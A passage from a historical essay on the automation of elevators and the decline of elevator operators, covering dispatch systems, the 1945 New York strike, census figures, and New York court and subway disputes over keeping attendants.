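By 1931 the operator could have less information about where the car would stop. Popular Science described an imaginary ride up the Empire State Building in which the attendant pressed a button for each floor that passengers called out. When someone in a hallway called the car, it stopped "entirely without the attendant's knowledge". If the car was full, the attendant could still pass its calls to the next available one, but that decision required only a look around the car.

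An operator who had the switches was not necessarily free to use them. The 1913 catalogue included a recorder that measured how far each car had travelled and counted its trips, so that managers could compare operators and see how much travel they had wasted on bad stops. An operator who stopped the car on a suspicion that proved wrong might look inefficient by this measure, though whether that mattered depended on the manager.

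### Doors

A careless operator could do the most harm with the doors. Li reports in *Woolworth Building Elevators* that around 1913, when the New York skyscraper opened, 85% of public elevator accidents involved operating the doors. Some operators left doors unlocked or started the car while people were still getting on or off. Otis equipped the Woolworth cars with door closers that cut the control circuit whenever the door was open. The operator still opened the door with a button, but could no longer move the car until the door had closed.

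Elevator World's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety* reports that another maker of safety locks said in its booklet that a proper lock must "compel the operator" and not leave the matter to the operator's judgment. Taking away the choice to run the car with an open door made the elevator safer, because nobody needed to do so on an ordinary trip. The emergency switch of 1925 restored that choice for fires and other exceptional cases.

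Power doors then replaced hand-operated ones, but at first only in cars with an operator. Gray describes two forms of what Otis called collective control, the system that grew out of the 1925 designs. With an operator aboard, the doors began to open automatically when the car was within a few inches of the floor, and the operator closed them with a lever. Without an operator, passengers opened and closed the doors by hand, even though power doors were available. Gray suspects that the builders did not yet trust power doors with no operator watching. If so, the operator was still useful for overseeing the doors, even though the car no longer needed one to find its floor.

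At the Empire State Building, a lamp signaled the attendant to start closing the doors, and the car left once they were shut. The elevator attendant could see the doorway and wait for a passenger halfway through it, unlike the cable car attendant who presses a button without a view of the line.

### Dual control

*Dual control*, which Gray calls a stopgap for busy buildings, let owners run the same elevator with or without an operator. At the morning, noon and evening rush hours, an operator drove it with the ordinary car switch. When traffic was light, someone turned a throw-over switch and passengers ran the car with push buttons, so the building needed only one part-time operator.

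The operator of a dual-control car had real power over it, controlling its movement and deciding when to stop. When the operator left, the automatic system ran the car by itself. Under Signal Control, an operator stayed in the car, but the machine handled the stops.

Dual control also shows that these owners wanted an operator to help with crowds. If they had thought the automatic car too dangerous to run alone, they would have kept an operator in the quiet hours too. In an advertisement, the Otis Elevator Company gave the same reason for keeping full-time attendants on cars that stopped automatically: attendants prevented overcrowding and got people on and off promptly. It also promised service "independent of the attendant's ability or alertness".

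Operators' wages gave owners a reason to automate further. In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building owners and managers that two elevators running around the clock would generally need four operators, costing about $4,000 a year in total. Otis sold the alternative and so had a reason to overstate the cost, but the figure works out to a modest $1,000 or so per operator.

### The visible starter and the hidden dispatcher

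In large buildings, a *starter*, not the operator, decided when each car left the ground floor, spacing departures so that the cars would not bunch together. According to the 1913 catalogue, the starter watched a board that showed each car's position and gave the operators coded instructions by buzzer. Some cars also had telephones. But the catalogue already offered a bell that could replace the routine part of this work by signaling departures at any interval from 10 to 60 seconds.

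The right interval between departures is the time a car needs for a round trip divided by the number of cars. If a trip takes four minutes and eight cars are running, one should leave every 30 seconds. *Method of Controlling Elevators*, a U.S. patent from the mid-1920s, describes a rotating cylinder that applied this rule. Its electrical contacts were 180 degrees apart for two cars and 45 degrees apart for eight. As each contact came around, it lit a white lamp on the starter's board and another in the car due to go up. Red lamps signalled the trip down. Managers could set the cylinder's speed to suit the building's height, the cars' speed and the average number of stops, and change it as traffic changed during the day.

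This left the starter with less to decide. In June 1927 New Zealand's *Greymouth Evening Star* reprinted a *New York Times* report on New York's elevators, now archived by Papers Past as *Elevator Traffic Jams*. The report said that in many buildings the electric go signal had reduced the starter "to the role of figurehead" and that in others it had "abolished him entirely". It did not name or count these buildings, so it is better evidence of how the change looked to an observer than of how common it was.

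The same report shows that starters sometimes kept some control over the cars even when the signals were automatic. In a large office building on lower Broadway, a synchronising clock kept the cars evenly spaced and sent them up from the ground floor at 30-second intervals. White and red lamps told operators when to leave, and a green one showed whether they were on time halfway up. The starter watched the cars' positions on dials and could send operators special orders in an emergency on the ground floor. A starter who could not send orders would have been only a figurehead, since the lamps already told operators when to leave.

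In another tall building, the person with the most control over elevator traffic was a dispatcher who worked in an office, out of passengers' sight. The dispatcher constantly watched a board with a vertical row of bulbs for each shaft, which showed where every car was, and directed the cars' movements. The dispatcher could also light signs on the different floors to tell passengers that a car was out of service or would skip their stop.

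Central dispatching predated 1927. The Woolworth Building had opened with a dispatcher on the main-floor balcony, who had a similar board and a telephone line to every car. When a car was too full to stop, the dispatcher passed the call to the next one. The Empire State Building later combined a human dispatcher with an automatic device that signaled attendants when to leave. The dispatcher could speed the device up, slow it down, or bypass it and use switches to start or recall cars.

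The hidden dispatcher had the information and the power to manage traffic across the whole building, but the bulbs showed only where the cars were. If a closing door caught a passenger's coat, the operator, not the dispatcher, would see it and could reach the safety switch.

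## Why operators stayed on automatic elevators and why they left

By the early 1930s machines did most of an elevator operator's driving, yet the number of operators in the United States kept growing until about 1950. The usual explanation is that riders were afraid. In 2015 the NPR reporter Steve Henn told this story in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* as a lesson for makers of self-driving cars. In his account, the industry had a driverless elevator by 1900, but people hated it and took more than 50 years to feel comfortable. The elevator historian Lee Gray told him that riders stepped in, then walked straight back out to ask where the operator was. After New York's operators went on strike in 1945, building owners demanded a change, and the industry tried to calm the public with advertisements, a recorded voice, a red stop button and a telephone. Gizmodo went further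 in its retelling, writing that the strike eliminated the job "for good".

Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter about automated vehicles, used to tell this story too, but after looking into it concluded in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap* (2026) that it was not quite true. Miller counts about 25 years between the first elevator that could run itself and the first office tower that used one, and credits "four ordinary forces", not a strike, with closing the gap.

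How long automatic elevators took to reach office buildings depends on what counts as automatic. The first office buildings with operatorless elevators that could answer several calls on one trip opened in 1950. That was 25 years after Otis engineers designed such a car, and 50 years after the push-button cars of 1900, which worked in houses and small apartment buildings.

### What the 1945 strike did

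On September 24, 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators, doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers walked out of New York's commercial buildings. In *Working Class New York*, the historian Joshua Freeman (2021) traces the strike to a long dispute over whether the owners would accept contract terms that a War Labor Board panel had recommended. More than 1.5 million people stayed home or milled around in the streets, at an estimated cost to the economy of $100 million. Freeman puts the fall in federal tax collections at $8 million a day, or about $40 million over five working days, whereas Henn described the $100 million as lost taxes.

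Many of those people would have stayed away even if every elevator had been automatic. A quarter of a million garment workers, for example, refused on principle to cross a picket line.

A mostly automatic elevator gave an owner little advantage over a manual one in a strike. On the first day of the 1945 strike, according to the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945), office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building, where 72 elevators normally ran. Those elevators had stopped at the right floors automatically since 1931, but an attendant still had to enter the floors and start closing the doors.

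The Health Care Blog quotes a writer who says that the public in 1945 refused to touch the controls, though they had often watched operators work the levers. This is weak evidence that people feared automatic elevators, because driving a lever-controlled car took skill and an office worker had good reason not to try it with a dozen people aboard.

The strike left the operators in a stronger position. Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers. According to the union's own account, SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*, the strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement.

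It was also one of several strikes. In 1936 more than 10,000 strikers returned to work in 2,500 buildings after a fortnight, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936). In 1943, a wire report also headed *Liftmen Strike* described thousands of people queuing in the lobby of the RCA Building, where only two of the 40 elevators were running. A newspaper clipping at Pessimists Archive shows that in 1947, two years after the strike that supposedly ended the job, 500 operators and other staff walked out and thousands of people again climbed the stairs. All but seven of the owners signed union agreements that day.

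Nationally, the number of elevator operators rose from about 87,000 in 1940 to 97,000 in 1950. The 1945 strike may still have pushed owners towards automation by raising wages and showing them what a stoppage cost. But the earliest office buildings known to have had fully automatic elevators opened in Dallas and New Orleans five years later.

### Why push buttons did not suit busy buildings

The first push-button elevators required passengers to do a lot. Elevator World lists eight steps: call the car, open the doors, get in, close the doors, press a button, open the doors on arrival, get out, and close the doors again. The car answered no other calls in the meantime. This was tolerable for a family in a house, but it could not have worked in a tower where hundreds of people arrived at nine o'clock, even if they had all been willing to ride without an operator.

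People did use automatic elevators where they suited the traffic. In 1926 an article in *The American Architect* recommended them for apartment houses partly because they had no operator. It promised tenants better service from a machine that "never loafs in the hallways" and never forgets to stop. The article is more like a sales pitch than a survey of tenants, but the pitch would have been odd if most tenants refused to ride alone. But apartment elevators were fairly slow and carried the same residents every day, so people who were comfortable in them might still have been nervous in a fast elevator on the fortieth floor.

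Elevators with Otis's 1925 design no longer had to answer calls one at a time, but passengers still worked the doors, and in a busy building every slow passenger delayed everyone else. In the earlier example of a building with eight cars and four-minute round trips, suppose each of 20 stops takes three seconds longer without an operator to hurry people along. The round trip then takes five minutes, and the building needs ten cars to keep one leaving every 30 seconds. The two extra shafts take up space on every floor that the owner could have rented out.

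This gives owners a reason unrelated to fear to keep operators. Otis Elevator Company used the same arithmetic to sell its attended elevators, promising owners that they would need fewer cars and attendants and have more space to rent.

Simple automatic cars also stopped for waiting passengers even when they were full. The engineer Charles Lerch, who had left Otis to start a company in Chicago, worked on this in 1953. According to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, some elevators already weighed their loads and ignored new calls above a certain weight. Lerch considered this unreliable because people's weights vary so much and the mechanism was hard to maintain. His alternative was a floor of square panels on springs, each with a small switch beneath it. Once people were standing on most of the panels, the car would stop answering calls.

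Lerch also designed a light to warn people in the hallway that someone was about to get out. A building in San Antonio installed it in 1954, with the word "OUT" flashing above the door. An operator could have done the same job by asking people to stand back.

Even inside Otis, not everyone thought operatorless elevators would work in offices. In May 1950 Joshua Shirley, a construction supervisor at the company, applied for a patent in which he called them "not practical" where traffic was heavy. He had an invention to promote, but he also had more than 30 years' experience of installing elevators. He proposed moving the operator from the car to a console, preferably on the first floor. A television camera in each car would show the operator the entrance, and the operator would ask passengers over an intercom where they were going, press the button for them and send the car off. This would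 also free space in the car.

### What changed around 1950

Otis was already selling a system that worked without the console. The Southeastern Architectural Archive's *NEW* (2011) identifies the Atlantic Refining building in Dallas as the first new office building with Otis's self-service "Autotronic" elevators. The California Company Building in New Orleans opened a few months later, in October 1950, with four of them. When one car left the first floor, another started down from the top to replace it.

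Time's *Goods & Services*, an item apparently from about 1950, reported on a similar installation at an insurance company in Evanston, Illinois. Otis said the system made self-service elevators practical in busy office buildings "for the first time". Its "electrical brain" gave priority to trips up in the morning and trips down at quitting time. Starters and dispatchers used to choose between these patterns, so the system replaced some of their judgment as well as the operator's.

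The doors had to improve too. A timeline by the elevator engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948. Attended cars had used power doors since the 1920s, so Nichols presumably means doors that could work without an attendant watching them. Otis (1960) later advertised electronic doors that detected a passenger in the doorway and reversed before touching anyone. Otis also made the same point about traffic as the example above, that a few seconds saved at each stop add up to hours in a busy building.

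Meanwhile operators had become more expensive than in 1927, when each cost about $1,000 a year. Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reports that the Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. To recover it in five years, each dismissal had to save about $6,150 a year. Consumer prices had less than doubled since 1927, so operators had become far more expensive in real terms.

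Automation cost much more in an existing building than in a new one. The Empire State plan works out at about $34,500 per elevator, while the Evanston system, in a new building, added only 2.5% to the price of ordinary attended elevators. If an attended elevator also cost roughly $34,500, the extra 2.5% would be less than $900, which the owner would recover in under two months by employing one fewer operator. This estimate is crude because it mixes prices from different years and different kinds of work, but the gap is so wide that a better estimate would hardly change the conclusion.

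Few office buildings went up for much of the 25-year gap. New Orleans built almost none in the two decades before the California Company Building, a period that covered the Depression and the Second World War. If other cities were similar, even owners who wanted a new kind of elevator had little opportunity to install one cheaply.

Building codes seem to have been less of an obstacle. Some local codes required a trained operator in passenger elevators but exempted fully automatic push-button cars. Owners in those cities could therefore do without operators by installing fully automatic elevators, even if the law didn't change.

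### Operators kept for nervous tenants

Some owners kept operators even after busy buildings could run without them, though it cost them money. These cases are the best evidence for the fear explanation. In 1954 *The New Yorker* reported that most elevators going into New York's big new office and apartment buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until owners were convinced that "the tenants have become brave enough to do their own button pushing". Gray's *Elevator World* article *Talking Elevators* quotes the report at length.

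The New Yorker piece was humorous, and it described what owners thought about their tenants, not what tenants had said. Owners in New York may also have kept operators to avoid restarting the fight with the union, since the ten-year agreement that ended the 1945 strike was still in force. Even so, the piece was written at the time and, unlike the stories about 1900, describes operators who stayed in their jobs after the elevators could run without them.

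An operator in one of these cars had no more control over its movement than a passenger did. The car stopped, levelled, and opened and closed its doors by itself, and anyone aboard could press the red emergency button. The operator would probably notice trouble sooner and know better what to do about it, and so could still provide some oversight. But if the owner kept an operator only to help tenants get used to the elevator, the operator could do the job by standing at the panel and looking calm.

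Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* gives two reasons why operators stayed, that elevators still needed them and that they made riders feel secure. These reasons seem to have mattered most at different times. In busy buildings before 1950, the need for operators is enough to explain their presence. After that, reassurance explains why some operators stayed for a few more years.

### Voices, stop buttons and telephones

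The same New Yorker report described a talking elevator. In the summer of 1954, the manufacturer Westinghouse introduced its "Phantom Voice" in one of the ten automatic elevators in New York's National Distillers Building. When the reporter got in and hesitated, a recorded voice asked for a floor. When the reporter held a door, the voice asked the reporter to let go. Pressing the red button stopped the car, and the voice explained what had happened and how to start again.

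Westinghouse had a breakdown message telling passengers that a protective device had stopped the car and that they should ring the alarm bell for the engineer. *Popular Science* reported a version that let passengers talk to an engineer through the car's speaker. A 1960 handbook lists a more soothing message: "Be calm; a protective device is now in operation".

Westinghouse kept each recorded message on a separate tape in the machine room. When something in the car triggered a message, the tape ran past a magnetic head, and cables carried the sound to a hidden loudspeaker. Otis introduced a competing system, "Elevoice", at a convention of building owners and managers in June 1955. It stored the messages on separate tracks around a magnetic drum, which turned once every three seconds, about the length of a typical message. Otis suggested that department stores could use it to announce the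 day's goods, which had been one of the operator's jobs in the 1925 department store design.

Most of the messages had more to do with keeping passengers moving than with calming their fears. They told passengers to press a button, step back in the car and stop holding the doors. *Engineering News-Record*, a construction magazine, described Elevoice as a way to eliminate "confusion" during the change to automatic elevators. Passengers who had spent years telling an operator where they wanted to go now had to run the elevator themselves, and many struggled. Confused and frightened passengers might both have been glad of an operator, so it is hard to tell how common fear was.

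Otis's push-button elevators had a stop button in the 1890s, long before elevators had a recorded voice. If the button, which Henn called the biggest calming device ever invented, had been enough to reassure people, it should have done so half a century earlier. The recorded voice explained what the button had done, and the alarm or speaker connected the passenger with someone who could repair the fault.

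These devices divided the operator's authority between the passengers and the engineer. Passengers could stop the car but knew little about it, while the engineer, who knew a great deal, was somewhere else and might learn of a problem only when someone called. This works well enough if automatic safety devices handle anything that happens too quickly for a call, such as a door closing on someone's arm. *Section 27-994* of the New York City Administrative Code requires an alarm in any elevator that runs without a designated operator, and in most types of building a telephone as well.

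The New Yorker expected the voice to be temporary. Owners would dismiss the operators once tenants got used to pressing buttons, and then silence the elevators. The reporter did not seem sorry that the operators would go, and preferred a talking elevator to a talking operator because the elevator would never tell jokes or try to sell sweepstakes tickets.

### How the job disappeared

The Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force, by Sex* includes national figures for elevator operators, rounded to the nearest thousand.

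| Census year | Elevator operators |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

Under the definitions the bureau used in 1960, there were 94,000 operators in 1950. The number fell by 18% in the 1950s and by 52% in the 1960s. AL DÍA News' *Will robots dis-employ us all?* cites a study by Robert Atkinson and John Wu that found a higher 1950 total of 114,473. None of these figures fits a sudden collapse after 1945. The decline started slowly and then sped up, as one would expect if new buildings opened without operators first and older buildings followed as their owners found the money to convert.

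New York seems to have changed faster. Thomas Shortman, a leader of the building workers' union, said in November 1963 that the number of operators in the city had fallen from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000, a drop of 71%. He expected the job to be gone within a decade. These are round numbers from one union leader, who had reason to emphasize the losses. The Empire State Building employed 100 operators for 74 elevators, and its conversion plan would leave 35 operators and 16 elevators that were not yet automatic. Few operators had foreseen this. In 1952, when *The Philadelphia Inquirer* asked some of them about Shirley's television system, they expected their jobs to be safe for many years. The system annoyed them less than passengers who pressed "up" when they wanted to go down.

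Automation rarely eliminates an occupation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist James Bessen (2016) followed the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 census to 2010. Some, such as boardinghouse keeper, disappeared because people no longer wanted the service. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because a different technology made them obsolete. Elevator operator was the only occupation whose disappearance Bessen attributed largely to automation. Quartz and others have repeated the finding as one occupation in 270. It does not mean that every operator had gone, because the census merges very small occupations into larger categories.

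Bessen explains this by the difference between automating part of a job and automating all of it. In the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but cloth became so much cheaper, and people bought so much more of it, that the number of weavers rose. The number of elevator operators also rose, more than doubling between 1920 and 1950 as machines took over levelling, stopping and signals. The cause was probably the growing number of tall buildings, and there is no evidence that it was cheaper elevator service. Each car still needed one person for the remaining tasks, so more cars required more operators.

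Some of those last tasks went to passengers instead of machines. Bessen distinguishes automation from self-service, in which customers take over work that employees used to do, as when travellers print their own tickets at an airport kiosk. By that definition, the elevator operator's job ended through both, since machines took over the doors and the driving and passengers began pressing the buttons themselves.

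Automatic elevators also gave some riders a new fear, that of being alone with a stranger. The 1963 report on Shortman's figures describes young women in New York who would not board an empty car and waited until perhaps half a dozen people were inside. No police figures showed that crime had risen as automatic elevators spread, but the fear remained, and better doors and recorded voices could not relieve it. Some newer buildings put television cameras in their elevators for the doorman to watch from the lobby. One doorman on East 61st Street said he had spotted a man he didn't recognise, gone after him and thrown him out.

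## Elevator attendants kept by legal order and by protest in New York

New Yorkers who disliked riding elevators alone sometimes managed to keep the operators. From the late 1940s, apartment tenants asked judges and rent officials to stop landlords from dismissing elevator operators, and some tenants got a lobby attendant instead. In 2018 and 2023, the subway workers' union defended the system's last elevator attendants, who rode in one car at each of five deep stations in upper Manhattan while the other cars ran without staff.

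### What a lease promised

The tenants first relied on their leases. In 1948 a trial judge barred a landlord from installing a self-service elevator because the lease promised "passenger elevator service". On appeal, the New York Appellate Division allowed the new elevator in *Goldberg v. Grant* (1948), but only if an employee operated and attended it at all times. The court gave no reasons for requiring an operator.

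*Michaels v. Macan Estates, Inc.* (Walter, 1950) concerned a 17-storey building on Broadway with 176 apartments. The judge reasoned that providing elevators was no more "elevator service" than providing taxicabs was taxi service, and ordered the landlord to keep at least one competent operator on duty day and night. The leases did not mention doormen, so the judge ordered nothing about them, but remarked in passing that an operator in constant attendance would help guard the entrance against prowlers.

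Other judges issued similar orders. In *Freeman v. 103 E. 86th St. Realty Corp.*, Benvenga (1949) ordered a landlord to staff one of a building's passenger elevators around the clock while the case continued. The subway later staffed elevators at its deep stations in much the same way.

The New York Appellate Division rejected the lease argument and reversed Walter's order in *Michaels v. Macan Estates, Inc.* (1951). Of the 176 tenants, 142 held leases that allowed the landlord to switch to automatic elevators. The judges held that the other 34 might have a claim for damages but could not make the landlord run manual elevators for the whole building. The fire rules did not help the tenants either, because they required only that someone who could run the elevator in a fire be in the building at all times.

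The landlord had tried to present evidence on the safety of automatic elevators, but the trial court had refused to hear it. The courts therefore decided who had promised what, without considering whether an operator made anyone safer.

### Essential services under rent control

Rent control gave tenants a better argument because it froze services as well as rents. State regulations required a landlord to keep providing the same essential services as on March 1, 1950, or on any later date that set the apartment's maximum rent. A landlord who wanted to convert to self-service elevators therefore needed permission from the State Rent Administrator, who could refuse it, attach conditions, or lower the rents if the tenants lost a service. Tenants now had to show what the operator did for them rather than prove that someone had promised them one.

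Two appeal decisions less than a year apart depended heavily on how that work was described. The New York Appellate Division's *R. E. Associates, Inc. v. McGoldrick* (1952) concerned a 14-storey building with 49 apartments. The Administrator had allowed the conversion only if the landlord provided a 24-hour doorman, although the building had gone without one for some years. A doorman would have cost as much as the elevator operators, so the landlord would have gained nothing from converting. Three of the five judges sent the case back and told the Administrator not to require a doorman if the building had none when the tenants signed their leases.

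Breitel (1953) reached the opposite result in *Jerlan Holding Corp. v. McGoldrick* for a 15-storey building on West End Avenue with 91 apartments and one passenger elevator. This building had also lost its doorman years earlier, and its leases also allowed conversion, but four of the five judges upheld a requirement for a round-the-clock lobby attendant.

Breitel answered that the Administrator was replacing part of the operators' work, not bringing back the doorman. The operators were on duty day and night, passed through the lobby, and controlled the way up to the apartments, which gave the tenants "incidental lobby protection". The landlord could pay for an equivalent or accept lower rents. Breitel called it "immaterial" that this might wipe out the savings from conversion.

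The dissenting judge, Van Voorhis, saw no real difference between the two cases. In both, the landlord would have to pay someone to stand by the door of a building whose tenants had signed leases that didn't include a doorman. The operators in the first building presumably passed through the lobby too. But Breitel at least asked the useful question of what tenants would lose when the operator left. The job title is a poor guide to that loss, because operators did much more than run elevators.

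The approach was hardest on small buildings. A landlord with one elevator replaced one operator per shift with one lobby attendant. A landlord with several elevators could replace several operators with one attendant and still save money.

The Administrator also wanted the attendant on West End Avenue to help people use the elevator. According to the trial judge, Hofstadter, in *In re Jerlan Holding Corp. v. McGoldrick*, the landlord had to make an employee available to invalids, sick people, children, and tenants with baby carriages or parcels. This duty was the closest to the attendant's old job, but it consisted of helping the passenger. The elevator ran automatically once the passenger or the helper pressed a button.

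### The extra attendant on Park Avenue

Justice Thomas Aurelio's opinion in *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver* (1957) gives the fullest account of what operators did besides running the elevators. The case concerned a luxury apartment house on Park Avenue with 20 storeys and a penthouse, where about 250 people lived in 111 apartments. It had two manual passenger elevators and a manual service elevator. A doorman attended the lobby from 8 a.m. to 1 a.m., and for the rest of the night one employee served as both doorman and elevator operator.

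The elevator and lobby staff guarded the lobby, answered the switchboard and announced guests. They also sorted and delivered mail, newspapers and packages, and helped tenants with luggage. The Administrator allowed the landlord to convert the passenger elevators on ten conditions, two of which the landlord challenged. One required a second attendant in the lobby, in addition to the doorman, from 8 a.m. to "12:00 p.m.", which probably meant midnight. The other required indicators on every floor showing where the two passenger elevators were.

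The landlord accepted that the Administrator could set conditions but argued that these two were unreasonable. Aurelio disagreed about the attendant. Without the operators, a single doorman would have to combine their other duties with the existing job, guarding the lobby, screening visitors, running the intercom, handling the mail and helping elderly or infirm tenants. A doorman helping a tenant out of a taxi cannot also stop a stranger from walking in. Aurelio concluded that the extra attendant was neither a luxury nor a duplicate of the doorman, and that tenants would lose protection they needed without one.

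Aurelio struck down the requirement for indicators, which would have cost the landlord almost $4,000, because it had no rational connection with the conversion. The building had never had indicators, so tenants already could not tell when the manual elevator was coming and would be no worse off waiting for an automatic one.

The attendant was by far the more expensive of the two. Sixteen hours a day comes to 112 hours a week, or nearly three full-time jobs. In 1963 the Empire State Building expected to save about $6,150 a year per operator. At that rate the post would cost roughly $17,000 a year, though wages in 1957 were presumably somewhat lower. The ruling therefore depended on what the tenants were losing rather than on the expense.

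After losing their elevator operator, the tenants still had a lobby attendant who served as a guard. The attendant could see who came in, call an apartment to ask whether a visitor was expected, and challenge anyone who was not. This was real work and carried some power, but it did not involve control of the elevator. Aurelio did not say the attendant would watch the car, stop it or free a trapped passenger. The attendant was not a figurehead, because nobody presented the attendant as a safeguard against the machine.

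An operator knew where a visitor had got off. Once the operator was gone, a stranger who talked their way past the lobby could ride to any floor unseen. An indicator on the ground floor would have given the attendant a small part of the operator's knowledge by showing where the car stopped, but Aurelio considered only how the indicators affected tenants waiting for the car.

### Basements, courtyards and lobbies

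Rent control gave tenants a say in elevator conversions but no veto, and they could also lose outright. In *Matter of Mintz v. McGoldrick* (1952), the tenant Copal Mintz challenged the Administrator's permission to convert two passenger elevators in a 15-storey building on Riverside Drive. New York's Appellate Division upheld the permission, although Justice Shientag dissented and would have annulled it. Mintz was probably the lawyer of that name who had represented the tenants in Breitel (1951), *Fireman v. Newcraft Assocs.*, another suit to keep operators in constant attendance.

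The conditions sometimes covered places far from the elevator. In the New York Appellate Division's *Punia & Marx, Inc. v. McGoldrick* (1956), the Administrator had required a basement attendant as a condition of an elevator conversion, partly in the belief that the fire stairs from the basement to the apartments could not be closed off. The landlord offered to fit the door at the foot of the stairs with a "Panic Exit Device", a latch that normally lets people push their way out but keeps the door locked from the other side. The judges told the Administrator to reconsider, without deciding whether the device was good enough. If it was, a latch could have done work for which the Administrator had required a permanent attendant.

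For one large complex, the Administrator decided that no conditions would be enough. *Matter of First Terrace Gardens v. McGoldrick* (New York Court of Appeals, 1956) concerned ten connected buildings on West 23rd and 24th Streets, with 969 apartments and about 2,000 tenants. The owner wanted to automate ten elevators and close eight of the ten lobbies to make room for 16 new apartments and offices. The owner proposed replacing eight operators with two lobby attendants and a system of identification cards, bells, clocks and special keys.

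The Administrator found no satisfactory substitute for the operators' presence, and the state's highest court upheld the refusal four to two. The judges worried about intruders, and about elderly tenants walking the length of a short city block indoors to reach a single crowded entrance. But they distinguished this plan from a simple elevator conversion, where they thought a lobby attendant gave ample protection. The closed lobbies were a large part of the problem, so the case is weak evidence that anyone considered the automatic elevators themselves unsafe.

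Operators did stay inside self-service cars in at least one building. In *Efef Associates, Inc. v. McGoldrick*, the landlord had obtained a rent increase on the understanding that operators would remain, and the judges required the landlord to keep them for as long as the increase lasted. The landlord could apply to remove them, but the Administrator could then lower the rents and require other attendants. The tenants were in effect paying extra for an operator, like the riders in the cable car example. In their short ruling, the judges did not mention whether these operators could do anything to the car that a tenant could not.

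Enforcing a permit's conditions could take years. *Konigsberg v. Caputa*, decided by the New York Appellate Division in 1960, concerned an August 1950 permit that allowed a landlord to automate six elevators in six buildings around a courtyard near West 86th Street. In return, the landlord had to keep a doorman, a courtyard guard and a switchboard operator on duty 24 hours a day.

By June 1957 the tenants were asking for lower rents because services had lapsed. They settled with the landlord that December but applied again six months later. In July 1958 rent officials lowered the rents because of faults in the intercom, stairwell locks, elevators and other equipment. The officials restored the rents in November after finding that the landlord had fixed enough of the faults. The tenants still complained about the doorman and the guard, and took the case to court.

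The tenants had an advantage over the inspectors in the cable car example because they lived in the building, could see whether the guard was in the courtyard, and stood to pay less rent if the guard was missing. They were less able to get the conditions a guard needs to be useful. In April 1958 the landlord agreed to install a new switchboard where its operator could see the entrance and the courtyard. But that autumn, officials reviewing the case thought it unjust to make the landlord move the equipment, because the 1950 permit had determined its location. The operator could therefore be on duty every hour of the week, as the permit required, without being able to see who was at the door.

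### The deep subway stations

Elevator operators were already rare in New York when the subway's elevator attendants made the news. The attendants worked at 168th, 181st and 190th Streets on the A line and at 181st and 191st Streets on the 1 line. The 191st Street station is the deepest in the system, about 180 feet below the street. Each station had at least one elevator staffed around the clock and others with no staff, according to *Union: Keep Elevators Staffed*, a report by TWU Local 100, the Transport Workers Union branch that represents subway workers.

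The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, had met local opposition when it proposed cutting the posts in 2007. It tried again in its preliminary budget for 2019, planning to empty the posts early that January and expecting to save $11 million over five years. The local news channel NY1 reported in October 2018 that the MTA had backed down after the union objected.

The MTA planned to give the attendants other tasks and did not intend to lay anyone off. They were cleaners on "restricted duty", meaning that injuries or medical conditions kept them from their regular work. The saving presumably came from having them do work that the MTA would otherwise have paid someone else to do. The union objected that the new tasks would be too hard on them physically.

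The union's public case for the attendants focused on riders. Derick Echevarria, a union vice president, said the attendants gave people a real sense of safety, especially at night, and were there to alert the police and prevent panic if something went wrong. Robert Kelley, who later held the same position, argued in TWU Local 100's *Union Fights MTA Staffing & Safety Cuts at 5 Northern Manhattan Stations* that deep stations can feel desolate and that riders worried about crime wanted more uniformed staff. Neither official claimed that the elevators needed attendants to run, which would have been hard to believe because unstaffed elevators ran alongside the staffed ones.

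A subway attendant who calls the police or calms a frightened crowd resembles the Park Avenue lobby guard, but rides in the car and looks like its operator. A rider could reasonably assume that the person at the panel knows how to deal with a fault. The union's description of the job mentions neither this skill nor any special control over the car.

The MTA's argument changed between 2018 and 2023. Work on new elevators began at 168th Street in January 2019, according to the MTA's *Replacing elevators at uptown A and 1 stations*, so the first plan would have removed the attendants before riders had the new equipment. By 2023 the project was largely finished. Elevator World's *NYC MTA Plans To Reassign Elevator Operators at Deep Manhattan Stations* (2023) reported a spokesman's statement that the new elevators' updated security and communications systems made it possible to move the attendants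 to cleaning work.

Cameras and an intercom can do some of what Echevarria described, since a rider can call for help directly, provided someone answers quickly. It is less clear that they can replace company. Participants in the bus experiments doubted that a remote link would be enough at night, and riders at a station 18 storeys underground may feel the same way at any hour.

### The 2023 lawsuit

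The Chief, a newspaper for New York's public employees, reported that the MTA planned to remove 19 attendants by July 16, 2023. Elevator World reported two dozen, and the union said 27. The figures may differ only because each source counted relief staff differently. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so five posts take 840 hours, or 21 full-time jobs of 40 hours, not counting cover for sickness and holidays.

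The union sued, and four elected officials joined as plaintiffs. One of them, Congressman Adriano Espaillat, had praised the MTA for completing the new elevators at the 181st Street station. The plaintiffs argued that the MTA had to hold public hearings before making the change, and that removing the attendants would violate the city's Human Rights Law by making the subway harder for disabled people to use.

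A judge first paused the plan, and on August 4 Acting Justice J. Machelle Sweeting ordered the MTA to keep the attendants. Elevator World's *Judge Keeps NY Elevator Operators in Place With Order* (2023) quotes Sweeting's finding that eliminating the attendants amounted to "a closing of the means of access to a subway station". The elevators would have kept running, so this description makes more sense for riders who cannot use an elevator without help, but Sweeting left disability rights for further hearings at the end of August.

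The order did not give riders a permanent right to an attendant. According to TWU Local 100, the MTA could still cut the posts after holding public hearings. Kelley predicted that the hearings would be uncomfortable because the MTA would have to defend cutting service while raising fares. Under rent control, by contrast, a landlord who satisfied the Administrator could dismiss the operators regardless of what the tenants thought.

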